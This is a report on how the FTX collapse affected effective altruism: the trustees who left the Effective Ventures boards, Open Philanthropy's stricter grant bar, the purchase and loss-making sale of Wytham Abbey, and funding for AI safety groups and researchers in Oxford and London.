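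A reply to MacAskill from a forum user called Jonas V shows how people can misremember even without a motive. Jonas V recalled predicting in late 2021 that FTX had a 10% annual chance of collapsing without its customers losing money. On checking the written record, Jonas V found that the prediction had been a 10% chance that customers would lose money, through hacks or bad investments but not fraud. By March 2022 Jonas V had lowered the figure to 5%. Jonas V had also told someone else about several worries, and later found that the person had forgotten most of them.

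MacAskill thought it would have helped most to know how badly FTX was governed, since it had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. Former Alameda staff had complained of a similar problem in 2018, saying that Bankman-Fried resisted basic financial controls. An adviser to the Future Fund could have followed up that complaint in early 2022 by asking who sat on FTX's board, without having to predict a fraud.

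MacAskill told the *New Yorker* that he did not recall seeing the warning posted in the leaders' private chat in July 2022.

In 2024 MacAskill blamed Bankman-Fried's hubris and general attitude to risk more than a calculation that went wrong, according to a forum summary, *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*. He discussed Bankman-Fried's motives again with Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. In March 2026 he returned to Harris's podcast for *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026), which covered the movement's recovery from FTX among other subjects.

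### The departures

Rebecca Kagan was the first trustee to leave over the handling of the crisis. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (Robinson, Ross and Beckstead, 2023) announced her resignation from EV US on 17 April and attributed it to disagreements with both boards' strategy over the previous few months. In January the EV US board had consisted of Kagan, Nicole Ross and Beckstead, and only Kagan and Ross could take part in FTX matters.

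Robinson and Eli Rose joined the board. Michael Plant, a forum commenter, pointed out that all four trustees worked or had worked for Open Philanthropy, and called this "a conflict of interest nightmare".

Kagan had planned to explain her decision but kept quiet for a year, because speaking would have been bad for her and she did not expect it to change anything. *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024) was blunter than the original announcement. In it, she criticised how leaders had behaved before the collapse and said that some of them had shown no interest in reform or investigation after it, but she supported the decisions to repay the FTX estate and break up the charities.

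Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of EV UK, left over a misconduct matter unrelated to FTX.

Beckstead left both boards on 23 August 2023. He had been unable to take part in matters related to FTX since November 2022, which also kept him out of many other decisions because the collapse affected so much of the charities' work. Rose and lincolnq (2023), in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, said that he and the other trustees had concluded he could not contribute enough to justify staying. One reader asked why this had taken nine months, since the restriction had applied from the start, but nobody replied under the announcement.

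MacAskill left EV UK's board on 21 September after more than a decade as a trustee, giving the same reason. According to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (lincolnq, 2023), he had announced earlier in the year that he planned to leave, but had intended to wait until the charity found new trustees. The search took longer than expected. MacAskill later wrote that he should have started building a larger board and preparing to leave it in 2017 or 2018. He had been a trustee, a Future Fund adviser and the movement's best-known advocate at the same time, and after the collapse the first two roles made it hard for him to act as an advocate.

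The last trustees from before the collapse left in early 2024. In February, Gledhill (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* that Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel would leave EV UK's board and Ross would leave EV US's board. All three had wanted to leave earlier, McCauley and Zabel by about a year, but stayed while the charities looked for replacements.

Robinson told the *Washington Post* that the charity had reformed its governance by replacing leaders on its board and staff. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* argued that this was misleading, because Kagan had resigned over what she saw as too little reform. Habryka said he had asked repeatedly and knew of no staff member the charity had dismissed over FTX. In October 2024 Robinson gave more varied reasons for the trustees' departures, including burnout, disagreement,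 and exclusion from FTX business. None of the announcements described a trustee's departure as a penalty for misjudging Bankman-Fried.

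## What grant and property records show about Wytham Abbey and AI safety funding

Funding changed within days of the FTX collapse, although the boards took more than a year to change. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the growth of effective altruism. By the time it lifted the pause around the end of the year, it had raised its funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar it requires to make a grant, so some work that would have qualified in October no longer did. The higher bar eventually led to the closure of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue that FTX had never paid for. AI safety groups in Oxford and London had to meet the same bar.

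### The higher bar

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how Open Philanthropy chose the new level. Staff ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They compared grants in pairs, asking which they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky also estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years, and used this to decide how far down the list to fund.

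About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had recently granted would clearly have passed, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed overall. He described the exercise as messy and said the final choice involved a lot of intuition.

FTX was only part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because its main donors held shares in Meta, and more people were seeking grants. But Alexander Berger, its chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and that losing this prospect more than halved the future funding it expected for work on catastrophic risks.

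Even with a higher bar for funding, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's spending in these areas to stay flat or rise, because so many good proposals now lacked a funder.

### Why Effective Ventures bought a manor house

Wytham Abbey is a Grade I-listed house about three miles from Oxford. Effective Ventures bought it on 1 April 2022 for £14.9 million to host workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million for the purchase, renovation and running costs. Civil Society called Effective Ventures "crypto-backed" in a headline about the house, but explained in the article that the money for the Abbey had not come from crypto.

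FTX still influenced the purchase. Berger wrote that FTX's huge promises had made money seem plentiful, which led Open Philanthropy to lower its own standard for making grants.

Claire Zabel, who assessed the proposal for Open Philanthropy, defended it on the movement's forum after the collapse. Her team wanted more people to take up careers reducing catastrophic risks. It had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in such work, and many said in-person events had strongly influenced them. Hiring a venue often cost $30,000 to $100,000, good ones filled up far in advance, and organisers sometimes found problems only once an event had begun. Because Effective Ventures could resell the house, the team put the real cost at a few million dollars.

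Zabel had doubts at the time because the purchase was moving quickly, renovation might cost more than expected, and nobody had worked out in much detail which events the house would suit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the trustee behind the proposal, did not want to run the venue himself, though he and his wife committed some of their own money to it. But Open Philanthropy was then experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to go.

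Zabel was also on EV UK's board, so she assessed a grant of more than £10 million to a charity she helped to govern. A forum commenter called Jack, who had worked in charities for 12 years, was astounded that Open Philanthropy had not had someone else assess it. Jason, another commenter, thought the conflict was fairly mild because Zabel gained nothing personally and he saw her as Open Philanthropy's representative on the board, where she could learn things that would help it judge grants. That is a reasonable defence of the funder, which can choose to take this risk with its donors' money, but a weaker one of EV UK, whose trustees had to decide independently whether the charity should own a manor house.

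Other critics objected to the secrecy. Effective Ventures had bought the house without announcing it publicly, and Open Philanthropy had not yet published a record of the grant, a delay that Zabel blamed on a backlog. No one had published the calculations either. One critic pointed out that the general argument that the house would save money on venues could have justified a price of £150,000 or £150 million.

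Supporters replied that people were fussing over the Abbey more than over much larger decisions about AI research because it is easy to have opinions about a house. One supporter, who later ran a research retreat there, noted that nobody complained when organisers hired venues that cost more per person per day. This is a fair point about the movement's attention, but it does not provide the requested figures.

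### The sale

By early 2024 Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell the Abbey. The two had agreed before the purchase that Effective Ventures would sell it if it was not cost-effective enough as a venue.

Max Daniel, who did most of the evaluation for Open Philanthropy, concluded that the running costs alone clearly exceeded what it would now pay for the benefits. He wrote that the Abbey would have comfortably passed the bar Open Philanthropy used before November 2022. He expected costs to fall and events to improve, but not by enough. The house also had too few bedrooms and bathrooms for some events. Daniel then considered whether Effective Ventures should keep the house with someone else's money and decided the capital would do more good elsewhere.

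Oliver Habryka suspected that concerns about reputation had decided the Abbey's fate. Berger had publicly listed his failure to object to the grant among his mistakes, because he had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people uninvolved in it. Habryka therefore doubted that a better evaluation would have saved the Abbey.

Daniel replied that reputation was among his ten most important considerations but not the top three, and that it mattered mainly because some organisations did not want to hold events there. His account is better evidence of why the Abbey failed its evaluation, since he did the evaluation and Habryka was guessing from Berger's post. But Daniel also said that if the figures had looked better, he would have spent more time on the wider damage to the movement's reputation, and would probably have counted it as a moderately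 strong reason against funding. He expected Open Philanthropy's leaders to look unusually hard at any recommendation to continue. So Habryka may have been right that better figures would not have been enough.

The sale closed on 11 November 2025, exactly three years after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Effective Ventures received £5.95 million, 60% less than the £14.9 million it had paid. It had already cut the asking price on property agents' advice, and it chose not to wait for the country house market to recover. The charity said it would use the proceeds for its own running costs and other charitable work.

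The size of this loss undermines part of the original case for the purchase. Zabel had thought Effective Ventures was unlikely to lose most of the investment, and one defender of the purchase expected the charity to recover at least half even in the worst market. A critic who wanted a plainer house at half the price had warned that a luxurious one would be harder to resell.

Effective Ventures reported seven trial events by June 2022, about 30 events in the following year and a target of about 40 for the year after. The project's funding ran out two months before that last year ended, but even if it met the target, the loss on the house comes to about £116,000 for each of the roughly 77 events, excluding staff, repairs and heating. The top of Zabel's range for hiring a venue was about £75,000.

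This comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who approved the purchase, because they expected to spread the cost over many more years. One person Open Philanthropy consulted before the sale guessed that keeping the Abbey open might look unwise in 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s.

### AI safety groups in Oxford and London

The Abbey's costs are fairly easy to trace, but the effect on AI safety groups is harder to measure. A group could lose a promised grant, repay one it had received, or fail to get a new one under funders' stricter standards, and few groups published figures for each.

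Total income at EV UK, which housed many of these groups, rose by £6.3 million to £62.0 million in the year of the collapse. It would have risen even without the FTX money that the charity later returned. Effective Ventures said in its accounts for the year to June 2022 that the affected projects had raised money elsewhere and cut planned spending where necessary. A year later it reported that they had all adjusted their plans or found other funding. It did not say how much each had cut, so some may have made large cuts.

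The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford kept growing after the FTX collapse, despite any funding it may have lost. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it spent $3.9 million that year and drew on $4.2 million in donations. It accepted 24 people onto its three-month fellowships, twice as many as in 2022. Its large donors included Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and the Fickel Family Foundation, and it was about to secure an Open Philanthropy commitment that would cover most of its costs for two years.

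Longview may have lost money more directly, if part of its Future Fund award never arrived. The award was for making grants, so the loss would have fallen mostly on grantees Longview had not yet chosen. Longview continued to advise donors and recommend grants. BlueDot Impact joined EV UK as a new project during this period, and Effective Ventures reported no FTX loss for it.

London's research groups are the hardest to assess. Effective Ventures' accounts and Open Philanthropy's figures don't separate London from other places, so they don't show what AI safety work in the city lost overall.

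The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed administrative trouble with the Faculty of Philosophy, its home at Oxford University. It said the faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020, two years before FTX collapsed, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the date of the freeze makes the FTX collapse an unlikely cause of the closure.

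Effective Ventures' accounts also suggest that the institute could still find donors. The institute had run up a deficit on its office at Trajan House, which it shared with Effective Ventures, because moving there cost more than expected. During the year to June 2023, it received enough to cover the deficit and its future office costs. So did the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre in the same building that studies how to do the most good. GovAI had left the university in November 2021 and could hire freely. The institute and GovAI probably fared differently more because of the university's rules than because of FTX.

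### Emergency money and individual researchers

Individual researchers had less protection than established groups. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, pandemics or community building. Grantees could apply if FTX had not paid them, or if they wanted to set aside money they had received so that they could return it. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of continuity, but it otherwise judged the applications by its usual standard and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It decided not to offer to cover grantees' clawback costs.

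Five months later a reader asked how many grants it had made, and got no answer on the forum page. Berger wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had helped some of the stranded organisations, but gave no total.

How quickly people could find replacement funding mattered as well as the amount. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student whose award never arrived, had nothing to repay, but he needed about £27,000 a year for fees and £18,000 a year to live on for four years. Howcroft reported that Kettnaker's college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another funder. He could not find one and left the next day.

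Many people in his position would have turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds that made small grants, mostly for AI safety. Its applications had risen from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. It too had raised its standard for funding after the collapse, and 28% of its grants from earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standard. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million left, roughly a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% of the applications that met the new standard.

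The delays were hard on applicants. One who applied in April wrote that two emails over four months had gone unanswered, and a fund manager apologised. Another person involved in making these grants wrote that even 12-month grants were difficult for independent researchers, and that shorter ones would leave many of them spending much of their time looking for jobs.

The shortage had other causes besides FTX. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and the two were now trying to separate. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) said the fund needed another $3.84 million over the next six months but expected only about $720,000 by default. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund's chair, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, planned to step down. Max Daniel, in the same position at a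 sister fund, left that role in August.

These changes made EA Funds more independent at a time when few other donors could fill the gap. The fund supported people in many countries, and its published totals do not show how many of those waiting were in Oxford or London.

### Government money and the position since

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. This was about six times what the Future Fund had awarded to AI projects worldwide by June 2022, though the government also meant the money to build up Britain's AI capabilities. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, based in London.

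The money was a poor substitute for a lost grant because it went to a government team, which could hire researchers and pay contractors but had no duty to rescue a charity or pay a student's rent. GovAI benefited indirectly, by advising officials and seconding staff to the department responsible for AI. Some of its former fellows took jobs at the new institute. At the end of 2023, an experienced researcher in London probably had more choice of work than before FTX failed, but someone who needed a few months' pay to enter the field had lost one funder and faced long delays at another.

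Since then, demand for the work has grown faster than the number of large donors. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* described demand for its work as greater than ever, but its two-year commitment from Open Philanthropy would last only until about mid-2026. Berger wrote in March 2024 that few other philanthropists were funding work on AI risk. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) added that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted. That leaves it less room to make up for missing donors. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025) still argued in its newsletter that AI safety needed more philanthropic money.

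None of these organisations has given a total for Oxford or London in 2025 or 2026. GovAI's growth and the government's institute suggest that the two cities have more AI safety work than before the collapse. But in mid-2022, a group that Open Philanthropy turned down could ask the Future Fund instead, and no private donor of that size has clearly replaced it.
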